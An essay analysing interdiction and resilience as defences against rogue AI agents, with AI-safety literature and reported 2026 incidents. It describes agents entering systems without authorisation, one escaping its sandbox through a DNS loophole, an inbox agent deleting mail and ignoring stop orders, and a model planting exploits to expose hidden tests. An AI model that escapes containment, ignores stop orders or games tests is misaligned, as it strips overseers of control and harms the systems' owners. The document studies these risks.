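# Interdiction and resilience as defences against rogue AI agents

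## Rogue AI agents and two ways to defend against them

A rogue AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals through its own actions, outside the control of any person responsible for it. A society can defend itself against such agents in two broad ways. Interdiction means that people or machines find, block, cut off or destroy the agent. Resilience means preparing whatever the agent might attack to resist harm, keep working or recover. Both have long histories in other fields, including public health, civil defence and counterterrorism. Their application to AI agents is recent, and became a practical matter in 2026, when agents from several leading laboratories entered computer systems without permission.

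### Agents, tools and loss of control

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent typically runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as opening a web page or running code, and ordinary software carries it out and feeds back the result. This repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Along the way, the agent may create files, send email or hand parts of the job to other agents.

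Non-agentic AI, also called tool AI, answers questions or produces designs on request and pursues no goals of its own in the world. A model that lists the flaws in a piece of software is a tool. The same model becomes an agent if it is given a network connection and told to exploit those flaws, so whether a system is an agent often depends on its set-up rather than its model. Bengio and colleagues describe research that tries to make the distinction within the model itself, by separating the ability to predict from the capacity to act. Developers could then use the resulting non-agentic systems as an extra check on agents they do not trust.

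Humans can lose control of an AI agent in several ways. The agent may be misaligned, which means that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent may also escape from the computers its operators meant to confine it to, or copy itself elsewhere. Or a person may release an agent on purpose and then be unable or unwilling to call it back. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards with further training. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay against building human-level AI, gives the example of self-reproducing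 agents that someone releases to make money and send it to a cryptocurrency wallet.

In one of the mildest cases, an agent briefly fitted the definition of a rogue agent while working on an email inbox. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked the agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), it deleted hundreds of messages and kept going after she sent stop orders from her phone, so she had to rush to her computer and shut down the process by hand.

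An agent that a human attacker directs is not rogue. Il Foglio reported that in July 2026 an actor with suspected links to China sent agents against Taiwan's government systems in twelve waves and took more than 2,500 personnel files. Those agents did what their operators wanted. The distinction is not always clear. In one session that Unit 42's security researchers observed, a model failed with one exploit and looked for a better target, though no human had asked it to switch. The difference may matter little to the victim, but it matters to anyone pursuing the attacker, because a directed agent has a human operator they can arrest or deter.

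Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, any longer, and people could win control back only at enormous cost or not at all. This would require capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them in that way, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel set a lower threshold in September 2026, counting any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, whatever the cost of recovery. Yue's runaway inbox agent would arguably meet the panel's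 definition, but it falls far short of the stricter one.

### What agents could do by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, though METR's confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon is far shorter for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of agents to estimate that the agents succeed four times out of five on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparable figure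 on METR's tasks was 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the speed of generally skilled programmers rather than specialists, but Naam estimates that this accounts for a tenfold difference at most. Agents do best on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as breaking into a computer, where an attempt either works or fails. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI restricts the model to approved security customers.

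By then, agents had shown this skill outside the laboratory. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that their models had accessed real systems without authorisation during research or security tests. The best-known targets were Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Australia's Medicare system. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security or otherwise affected them.

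People disagree about whether any of these agents should be called "rogue". Deven Desai, a scholar of technology law, rejects the word in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026). He argues that only humans go rogue, that software without clear limits will pursue every available option, and that headlines about rogue agents excuse the companies by implying that they could have done little. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has suggested that the problem is likely "as simple as engineering", according to Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports give this view some support. They put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that left agents online, and on very hard or impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic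 admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes the opposite view. He told an audience in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents, Hindustan Times reported.

Bad containment explains much of this, but not all of it. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, actively worked around existing restrictions, as Tom's Guide points out. Later in the year another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) through a loophole in the system that translates website names into addresses, so containment has not been simple so far. Models have also cheated in tests, and METR (2026) detected a higher rate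 of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

Much of the dispute is about blame, and Desai is right that the companies bear it, but a defence has to work whoever is at fault. Knowing that the agent's maker should have set tighter limits does not help the owner of a server under attack, and better containment at four companies would not stop someone from building an agent from a published model and releasing it on purpose. "Rogue" therefore means here only that the agent is outside the control of anyone responsible for it, not that it wants to rebel.

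### The burglar and the house

There are two ways to deal with the threat of a burglar. The police can arrest him, or the householder can fit good locks, buy insurance and keep nothing irreplaceable in the house. An arrest stops that particular burglar, which also helps the neighbours, but someone has to identify, find and catch him. Locks and insurance work against any burglar, even one nobody knows about, and they work while everyone is asleep, but they leave him free to rob other houses.

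In the case of burglary, arresting the burglar is interdiction, while locks, insurance and keeping no heirlooms in the house are resilience. Against a rogue AI agent, interdiction means tracing the computers on which it runs, cutting them off from the network or from power, and deleting its copies. For resilience against AI-enabled cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues list measures such as multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password insufficient; internal network barriers, which isolate an infected part while backup systems keep critical operations going; and offline backups, from which an organisation can rebuild without paying a ransom. Each of these works in the same way against a rogue agent, an agent directed by a criminal, and the criminal himself. Some measures fall between the two approaches, as a burglar alarm does, because it is part of the house but is of little use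 unless somebody responds.

Rogue AI agents are harder to defend against than the burglar in the household example. The burglar sleeps, fears prison and cannot copy himself. He also robs one house at a time, whereas OpenAI's investigation of its own agents reached dozens of outside organisations within weeks.

### Why the choice matters

A rogue AI agent on the internet might copy itself from one rented server to another and change its method whenever someone blocks it. By the time a human security team has noticed it, worked out what it is doing and agreed on a response, the agent may have moved. An AI defender could act at the same speed, but it would need the skill to break into machines its owners do not run, because the rogue agent would be hiding on some of them. It would also need permission to take servers offline before a human has approved each step, since every wait for approval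 would let the rogue agent get ahead again. Finally, it would have to withstand the rogue agent's attempts to disable it, and a system that resists shutdown by an enemy may well resist shutdown by its owners.

An autonomous defender of this kind would have the properties that make people afraid of rogue agents. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment that bear on the risk of losing control: how critical the surrounding systems are, how much access the AI has, and what permissions it holds. The defender would score high on all three by design. Keep The Future Human argues in a footnote that a "good" AI could perhaps help contain agents that somebody has let loose, but only if people delegate huge authority to it, and that this delegation is itself a way of losing control.

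Bengio and colleagues warn that leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so a defender's good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence of how it will behave in the field. A defender must also judge whether a suspicious program really is a rogue agent, and whether stopping it justifies shutting down, say, a hospital's network. No automatic check settles such questions, and agents remain weak at work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's update of November 2026, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A defender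 built on the models of late 2026 might therefore be skilled at breaking into systems but poor at judging when it should.

The judgement may improve, but so will the attackers. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Human researchers also still direct the work. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a defender that can match rogue agents one year may be outclassed the next,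 and its owners will feel pressure to make it more capable and supervise it less.

Limits on the defending AI can ease the dilemma. Humans might approve its drastic steps and leave the routine ones to it, or it might have authority over only a few networks. Every such limit adds safety but reduces speed or reach, and nobody knows how much speed the task will demand.

Resilience offers an alternative that requires no authority over anyone. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) expect any digital environment to contain some agents that have gone rogue and some that their makers never aligned, and conclude that the environment must be resilient enough to absorb them. If secure software, spare capacity and good backups could hold the damage from rogue agents to a tolerable level, nobody would need to build the autonomous defender. It is far from certain that they could, because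 Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI. Resilience may also be enough to protect a bank's records but useless for some other target, and each task it leaves uncovered would still require a decision about how much freedom to act a defender needs for that task alone.

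## Prevention, protection, mitigation and recovery

A defender can intervene against an attack at four stages. Prevention makes an attack impossible, either by ensuring that nobody has the means to launch one or by leaving nothing within reach to attack. Protection makes an attack fail or do less damage when it meets its target. Mitigation limits how far the damage spreads. Recovery then restores what the attack destroyed.

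A measure's category depends on when it takes effect, which may be long after it is installed. A fire door is mitigation, even though the builder installed it years before the fire. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that courts impose penalties after the harm, but that the threat of a penalty has its main effect earlier, while a would-be attacker is still deciding whether to act.

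Each of the four postures can involve both interdiction, which acts on the attacker, and resilience, which acts on the thing attacked. If a rogue agent set out to disrupt a city's water supply through the computers that control the pumps, the water company and the authorities would have options of both kinds at every stage.

| Posture | Interdiction: acts on the agent | Resilience: acts on the water supply |
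|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Shut down the agent's servers before it finds the company | Keep the pump controls off the internet |
| Protection | Recognise the agent's attempt to log in and block it | Patch the software and demand a second proof of identity from everyone |
| Mitigation | Cut off the machines that the agent has taken over | Work the pumps by hand and draw on reservoirs |
| Recovery | Find and delete dormant copies of the agent | Rebuild the control software from offline backups |

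Resilience can begin before any attack, as when the water company takes its pump controls off the internet, and interdiction can come near the end, when people hunt for dormant copies of the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains why that hunt matters. Containment stops an incident by cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it depends on. If people lift the containment before they have removed the AI, the incident can start again, because the AI may have left clones on other devices. The water company could therefore lose its pumps again even if its backups were perfect.

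### Three published schemes

Researchers have divided the same course of events in different places, and they attach the word "resilience" to different parts of it.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe three layers of defence in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response lowers the chance that it grows into a global catastrophe, on a scale that might threaten the future of civilisation. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, for instance because people in isolated places survive and rebuild. This sense of resilience is very narrow. A city's spare reservoirs would belong to response, since they help keep a local disaster from growing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the United Nations' disaster office uses "response" for emergency services during and just after a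 disaster, and "resilience" for everything from resisting a hazard to recovering from it.

One of their examples is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class the last stage of this scenario as an "agency risk", in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everybody, and they warn that such an actor may anticipate people's plans for survival. A shelter that would protect its occupants during a pandemic is therefore much less useful against an agent that is searching for shelters.

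Bernardi and colleagues start instead from harm that involves AI, and trace it through five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Measures aimed at the first two steps change the AI or limit who can get it. The other measures, which they call adaptation, reduce harm without doing either. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the consequences when it does.

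In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The harmful use is the cyberattack, the initial harm might be an electricity grid going offline, and the impact is the loss of life and economic damage that follow. For avoidance, they suggest international agreements on tracking and prosecuting cyberterrorists, and better detection of intruders in infrastructure networks. Defence includes AI that finds and patches security flaws, and networks through which organisations warn each other of attacks. Their remedies are compensation, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid.

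Adaptation contains both interdiction and resilience, because prosecution acts on the attacker, whereas patches, generators and drills act on what the attacker wants to harm. In another of Bernardi and colleagues' cases, institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI until no human can oversee them effectively. One proposed remedy is for government agencies to strip harmful AI decision-makers of their power, which is interdiction at the last step of the chain. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing responses and carrying them out, rather than a class of measures.

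The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts resilience measures into four functions. Resistance reduces the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal life, and adaptation changes society so that the next shock does less harm. The report notes that a single measure may serve several of these functions. The three schemes correspond roughly to the four postures as follows.

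| Posture | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Bernardi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Prevention | Avoidance, or changes to the AI itself | Resistance |
| Protection | Prevention | Defence | Resistance |
| Mitigation | Response | Remedy | Absorption |
| Recovery | Response or resilience, depending on scale | Remedy | Recovery and adaptation |

Bengio and colleagues list the screening of DNA orders, identity checks on the customers who place them, and outside audits of AI systems before release as forms of resistance. In the scheme of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, all of these would be prevention. The *International AI Safety Report* is inconsistent about whether resilience includes resistance, because its glossary defines resilience as the ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks, and leaves out resisting them. A government could therefore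 spend its whole "resilience" budget on resistance measures and have very little that would help once an attack had got through.

The broad usage exists because people who work on AI policy tend to draw their main distinction between changes to the AI model and everything the rest of society can do. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that explains the avoid, defend and remedy scheme for general readers, compares the two to cutting carbon emissions and building flood defences. The distinction helps in deciding what to ask of developers, but not in deciding whether a defence needs somebody to act against an attacker, because police work and sandbags are both things the rest of society can do.

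Researchers classify insurance differently depending on which of its effects they have in mind. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss it under prevention, because it can make those who run risks bear the expected cost of accidents. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* treats it as a remedy, because it pays back the victims of a scam. Bengio and colleagues list it as adaptation, because it encourages long-term investment in safety.

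More recent work still defines resilience broadly. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) divide the subject into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and they count measures that make shocks less likely as part of adaptive capacity. They also warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, and mention the objection that it shifts responsibility to people downstream, who then have to adjust to a technology as if it were inevitable. In the *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a separate area of research because growing numbers of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. Yet they include DNA screening in this area, although almost any other definition would count it as prevention.

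### Multiplying the layers

Sorting defences into layers also makes it possible to calculate with them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past the first layer and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The same rule works for smaller disasters. Suppose that, over some period, an attack starts with probability 0.1, that an attack which has started spreads with probability 0.3, and that one which has spread becomes irrecoverable with probability 0.2. The risk of an irrecoverable outcome is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three factors halves the risk, to 0.003.

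The same cut in probability can lower the risk by different amounts, depending on the factor. Taking 0.05 off the probability that an attack starts lowers the risk by 0.003, but taking 0.05 off the probability that it spreads lowers it by only 0.001. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their money. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is almost certain to be global, and there may be little anyone can do to halve that probability, so the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, the cheap improvements in any one of them soon run out, so a large budget should be split among all three. A small budget may run out first, in which case it can be right to spend it all on one layer.

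The three probabilities can be multiplied even if the layers are not independent, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. Mistakes arise when someone estimates the layers separately. For example, the figure of 0.2 might come from recovery exercises in which the telephones and the power supply worked. If an attack that has spread usually takes both down, the true figure might be 0.8, making the risk 0.024, four times the original estimate. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is a serious worry wherever the defences themselves run on computers.

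The claim about halving also assumes that changing one layer leaves the others unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered such interactions. They note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, which would weaken a later layer, but might also hinder someone planning an attack. Gruetzemacher describes an interaction that favours the defender. Shutting down networks or power to contain a rogue AI could itself kill people, but leaders who know that their country has food stocks and spare power are more likely to order the shutdown in time. Spending on reserves would then reduce both the chance of spread and the chance of an irrecoverable outcome. If it halved both, the risk in the numerical example would fall to 0.0015.

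An attacker that can choose its method is harder to defend against, because it may respond to a stronger layer by looking for a way round it. If it finds one, the factor that the defender had halved in the calculation rises again. The figure of 0.006 also assumes a single agent. With ten such agents, each carrying that risk independently, the chance of at least one irrecoverable outcome would be about 0.058. Copies of the same agent would not be independent, so the real figure could be lower, but a larger number of agents could still offset much of the reduction in risk that comes from adding layers.

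Finally, the rule measures only the worst outcome. In 1,000 periods like the one in the example, 100 attacks start, 30 of them spread and 6 become irrecoverable. Halving the first factor leaves 50 attacks, of which 15 spread and 3 become irrecoverable. Halving the last factor also leaves 3 irrecoverable attacks, but 100 still start and 30 still spread. The two options are equal for someone who cares only about extinction, but anyone who also counts the victims of ordinary attacks has a reason to prefer the earlier layers if the costs are the same.

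### Hard cases

Some measures are hard to classify even with exact definitions. It helps to ask what the measure acts on and whether it has to identify the attacker to work.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests and refuse dangerous sequences. This is interdiction because it blocks an attacker from getting supplies, and prevention because it does so before an attack is possible. It is not resilience in the sense of acting on the thing attacked, since a refusal leaves the public exactly as vulnerable to infection as before. The company only has to recognise the sequence, although the identity checks that often go with screening do look at the customer. Bengio and colleagues count screening as resilience because it happens out in society rather than inside an AI model. Under Bernardi and colleagues' definitions, it would be avoidance, since it denies the user a key resource.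 A clerk or a simple program with a good list could do the screening, so some interdiction does not need a hunter.

Software patching is easier to classify. A patch changes the target and works against anyone who tries the flaw it closes, without the defender needing to know who that is, so it is resilience, and normally protection. Classifications of patching differ mainly because of timing. Bengio and colleagues have in mind patches that owners install before any attack, and call this resistance, while Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues discuss faster patching together with incident response. If a malicious program is already moving through a network, patching the machines it has not yet reached is mitigation. Patching during an attack may become more common, because new AI models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent,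 according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues. Owners who cannot install patches as fast as others discover flaws will do more of their patching during attacks.

Quarantine combines interdiction and resilience. An infected computer, like an infected person, is both a victim and a means of spread, so isolating it cuts off the attacker inside and shields the machines outside. Defenders must detect, or at least suspect, which computers are infected, but they need not know where the infection came from. Bengio and colleagues classify quarantine and the automatic shutdown of infected systems as absorption, because the rest of society can carry on. Gruetzemacher classifies "targeted isolation" as response, because it contains an adversary. A permanent barrier between two parts of a network is purely a resilience measure, because it treats all traffic alike. Isolating a particular machine on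 suspicion is interdiction, and the defender may isolate the wrong one. Cutting off every machine removes the need to identify the infected ones, but few organisations could sustain this for long.

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. The halt responds to a symptom and acts on the market, so it works without identifying anyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite two studies that disagree about the cause of very sudden price jumps. One attributes them to trading algorithms, and the other attributes most of them to individual large orders. A halt works the same way whichever is right, so it is a form of resilience that acts while damage spreads. Gruetzemacher nevertheless treats market halts, like the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, as a model for response because they operate during an incident. The proposed "circuit breakers" for AI also include automated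 kill switches, which are interdiction because they act on the AI system.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as many AI agents setting each other off faster than humans can follow. Breaking the link between the agents often ends such an episode. Because an adversary adapts, Gruetzemacher recommends countering one with measures that people authorise and escalate step by step. This distinction is sound, because a rogue agent could wait out a trading halt, or trigger one on purpose if it wanted trading to stop.

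Deterrence causes the most confusion because the word names an effect on the attacker's decision, which many different measures can produce. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which discourages an attacker by making success unlikely, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty. Good protective measures can deter by denial without any extra measures, and the defender doesn't need to identify the attacker. The attacker only has to notice the protection and conclude that an attack is unlikely to succeed. Punishment requires the defender to find out who was responsible and to threaten something the culprit fears losing. It can deter a person who releases an agent, but nobody has shown that it deters the agent itself.

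Gruetzemacher argues that resilience would deter an adversarial AI by denial, since an AI considering a takeover would be less certain of success against a well-prepared society. The argument assumes an agent that plans far ahead and gives up when the odds are poor. The behaviour of agents in 2026 offers little support for that assumption. The model that Unit 42 observed, for example, looked for another target when its exploit failed, so the next machine still had to withstand the attack.

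## The argument that resilience makes an autonomous defender unnecessary

Defender agency is the extent to which a defence depends on someone or something choosing actions against a particular attacker during the attack. It has four levels.

A thicker wall involves no defender agency, because engineers choose its thickness in advance and nobody needs to act during an attack. A circuit breaker follows a preset rule, cutting the current whenever it exceeds a fixed value, whether the cause is sabotage or a faulty appliance. One level higher, a human decides with advice from tools, as when a security analyst reads an AI system's summary of suspicious traffic and chooses which server to disconnect. At the highest level, an autonomous AI agent chooses and carries out the countermeasures. It might trace a rogue agent through rented servers and disable each copy without waiting for approval.

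Both interdiction and resilience can involve any of these levels of agency. Working a city's pumps by hand is resilience, but people still have to decide when to start and which districts to supply first. Screening DNA orders against a list is interdiction by a preset rule. A defence's agency is also separate from the power of its technology. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) sorts defences by the AI they require: none, AI too weak to take over the world, or AI strong enough to do so, which would have to follow its owners' intentions reliably. This scale measures the AI's capability, which can be high even when the resulting defence has no agency. For example, a very capable AI could design a better wall, and its owners could then switch the AI off.

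### Four premises

The argument that resilience can replace an autonomous defender runs as follows:

1. A hardened society limits every serious attack to damage from which it can recover.
2. People with non-agentic AI can build and maintain the hardening.
3. They can update it as fast as attackers learn.
4. An attacker left at large does not outgrow the design basis, which is the strongest attack that the builders designed the defence to withstand.

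Therefore, society needs no autonomous AI defender.

The second premise matters because a society that needed a powerful AI agent to build its defences would already have taken the risk it hoped to avoid. Non-agentic systems, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio has proposed, would have to build them instead. The third and fourth premises concern different dangers. An attacker may learn new ways past the same defences, or it may grow by acquiring more computers, money or machines until it can overwhelm them with known methods. Because resilience leaves the attacker at large, the argument has to assume that this growth stays within bounds.

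The conclusion rules out only an AI with its own authority to hunt rogue agents. It allows preset rules and human decisions, including the human-authorised shutdowns in Gruetzemacher's framework. If a premise fails for some target, an autonomous defender would not necessarily protect that target any better. Later sections test the premises against evidence from biology, infrastructure, software and military history.

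### Limits that bind any intelligence

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American think tank, makes one of the most ambitious cases for the first premise. They hypothesise that people can build reliable safeguards even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because it would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They propose using these limits, some of which earlier RAND work had identified, as "primitives", the basic building blocks of secure systems. A separate RAND analysis provides a practical reason to have safeguards in place beforehand. In it, Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, and that "hunter/killer" AI is speculative and could itself lead to a loss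 of control.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their hypothesis with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI named AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan's assumed powers grow, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defences. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment with Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals), adopt encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

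A one-time pad pairs each bit of the message with a random key bit and flips the message bit if the key bit is 1. Because the key is random, each bit that AIvan intercepts is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was. AIvan therefore learns nothing about the message except its length, however much computing power it has. But Alice and Bob need a key as long as the message, and they must exchange it safely, keep it secret and use it only once. A sensible attacker would therefore try to get the key instead of trying to break the encryption.

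Ordinary encryption offers a weaker guarantee, because it relies on mathematical problems that seem to take too long to solve. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that the theory of hard problems mostly concerns methods that must solve every instance, so a particular instance may still be solvable another way. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. Both respond to the broader claim that computational limits will keep AI weak. The RAND hypothesis does not need a claim that broad, because cipher designers can choose hard instances, but it still rests partly on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

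The physical limits apply to prediction as well. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that tiny uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until no intelligence can predict its motion. This makes elaborate plans risky for an attacker, though one that can watch events and adjust has less need to predict them. Defenders also face limits. Abeliuk, Rahwan and several co-authors (2021) argued in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that the limits of computing make total containment of a superintelligence impossible in principle. This is a bigger problem for a defender that must judge what an unknown program will do than for a pump with no network connection.

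Critics of the RAND hypothesis object that human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards it relies on. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection. A Faraday cage is little use if an attacker can persuade someone inside to carry information out. Such attacks exploit equipment and staff without breaking any law of mathematics or physics, so mathematical and physical limits cannot establish the first premise by themselves.

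Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that no defence is perfect. They argue that each layer uses up the attacker's time, computing power or energy and makes detection more likely, which gives human defenders a chance to observe, respond and adapt. This is reasonable, but their defence relies on human decisions during the attack and works only if humans can decide quickly enough.

They also propose safeguards against persuasion, such as requiring several people to authorise an action or splitting a secret among them. If an AI can persuade any one person with probability 0.1, and three people must agree independently, it gets all three approvals with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If it tries this at 1,000 separate sites, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent, but on average somebody will refuse at 999 of them, and anyone who refuses might raise the alarm. The approvals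 may also not be independent, because one convincing forged order from a shared superior could fool all three people at once. Whether the safeguard is good enough depends on how much harm a single success can do.

Alice and Bob also have only one message to protect, whereas a society has food, water, nuclear power stations, weapons and self-driving cars. Critics doubt that it could guard them all with chains of trustworthy people. Some still want governments to try, because protecting the targets would work whether the AI came from a leading laboratory or from someone who had downloaded a published model.

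### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours progress over fixed limits. His essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, presents his views. He advocates defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make people more resilient and better defended against physical and informational threats. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, list examples including stronger fortifications, the Starlink satellite network and new vaccine platforms.

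In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied the idea to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published three months earlier. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 silently infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though people in it cure cancer and ageing by 2029.

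He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, instant warning of infection threefold, and a stronger immune response in the airways 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20, which he claims would stop even measles. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out only when that number falls below one. An 18-fold cut would just about be enough, but the tenfold cut at the bottom of his range would not. These reductions also depend on most of the world adopting the measures.

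Buterin expects defenders to win at cybersecurity in the end, because if everyone has AI that can find bugs or prove code correct, developers can remove flaws before releasing software. He concedes that some flaws will remain, since human intentions are hard to specify and companies will keep writing careless code where security isn't critical, but he thinks neither exception applies to systems that keep people alive. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not produce secure code, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. His trend line for falling bug rates is weaker evidence, since it came from an AI-generated survey and assumed the best security techniques. GPT-6 Cyber has since shown that AI can find bugs in bulk, but it is not widely available, and Buterin's argument depends on such tools being so.

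Buterin names three conditions for these countermeasures to protect more than a few hobbyists. Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and must not dominate information so completely that nobody wants to fight back. He therefore prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt all the wolves, and warns that a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it for attack. He continued the theme in May 2026 in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), discussing "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without removing individual freedom.

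Buterin's programme still relies on capable AI on the defenders' side. He wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and checks what they see online, and he expects the world's second-strongest AI to fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. A non-agentic tool can flag suspicious messages, but an AI that re-equips the world's buildings within a few years would probably need to be an agent. Buterin makes a good case against handing defence to a single dominant AI, but this does not establish the second premise, that non-agentic AI is enough.

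In his reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that armour is preferable where it is feasible, but pointed out that societies hunt murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He also asked who would build the defences. In his scenario humans never learn to make AI loyal to anyone, so the only systems able to develop the protective devices are AIs whose goals would be served if the devices failed. Abram Demski added in the discussion under the post that these AIs could produce poor versions of any technology that stood in their way.

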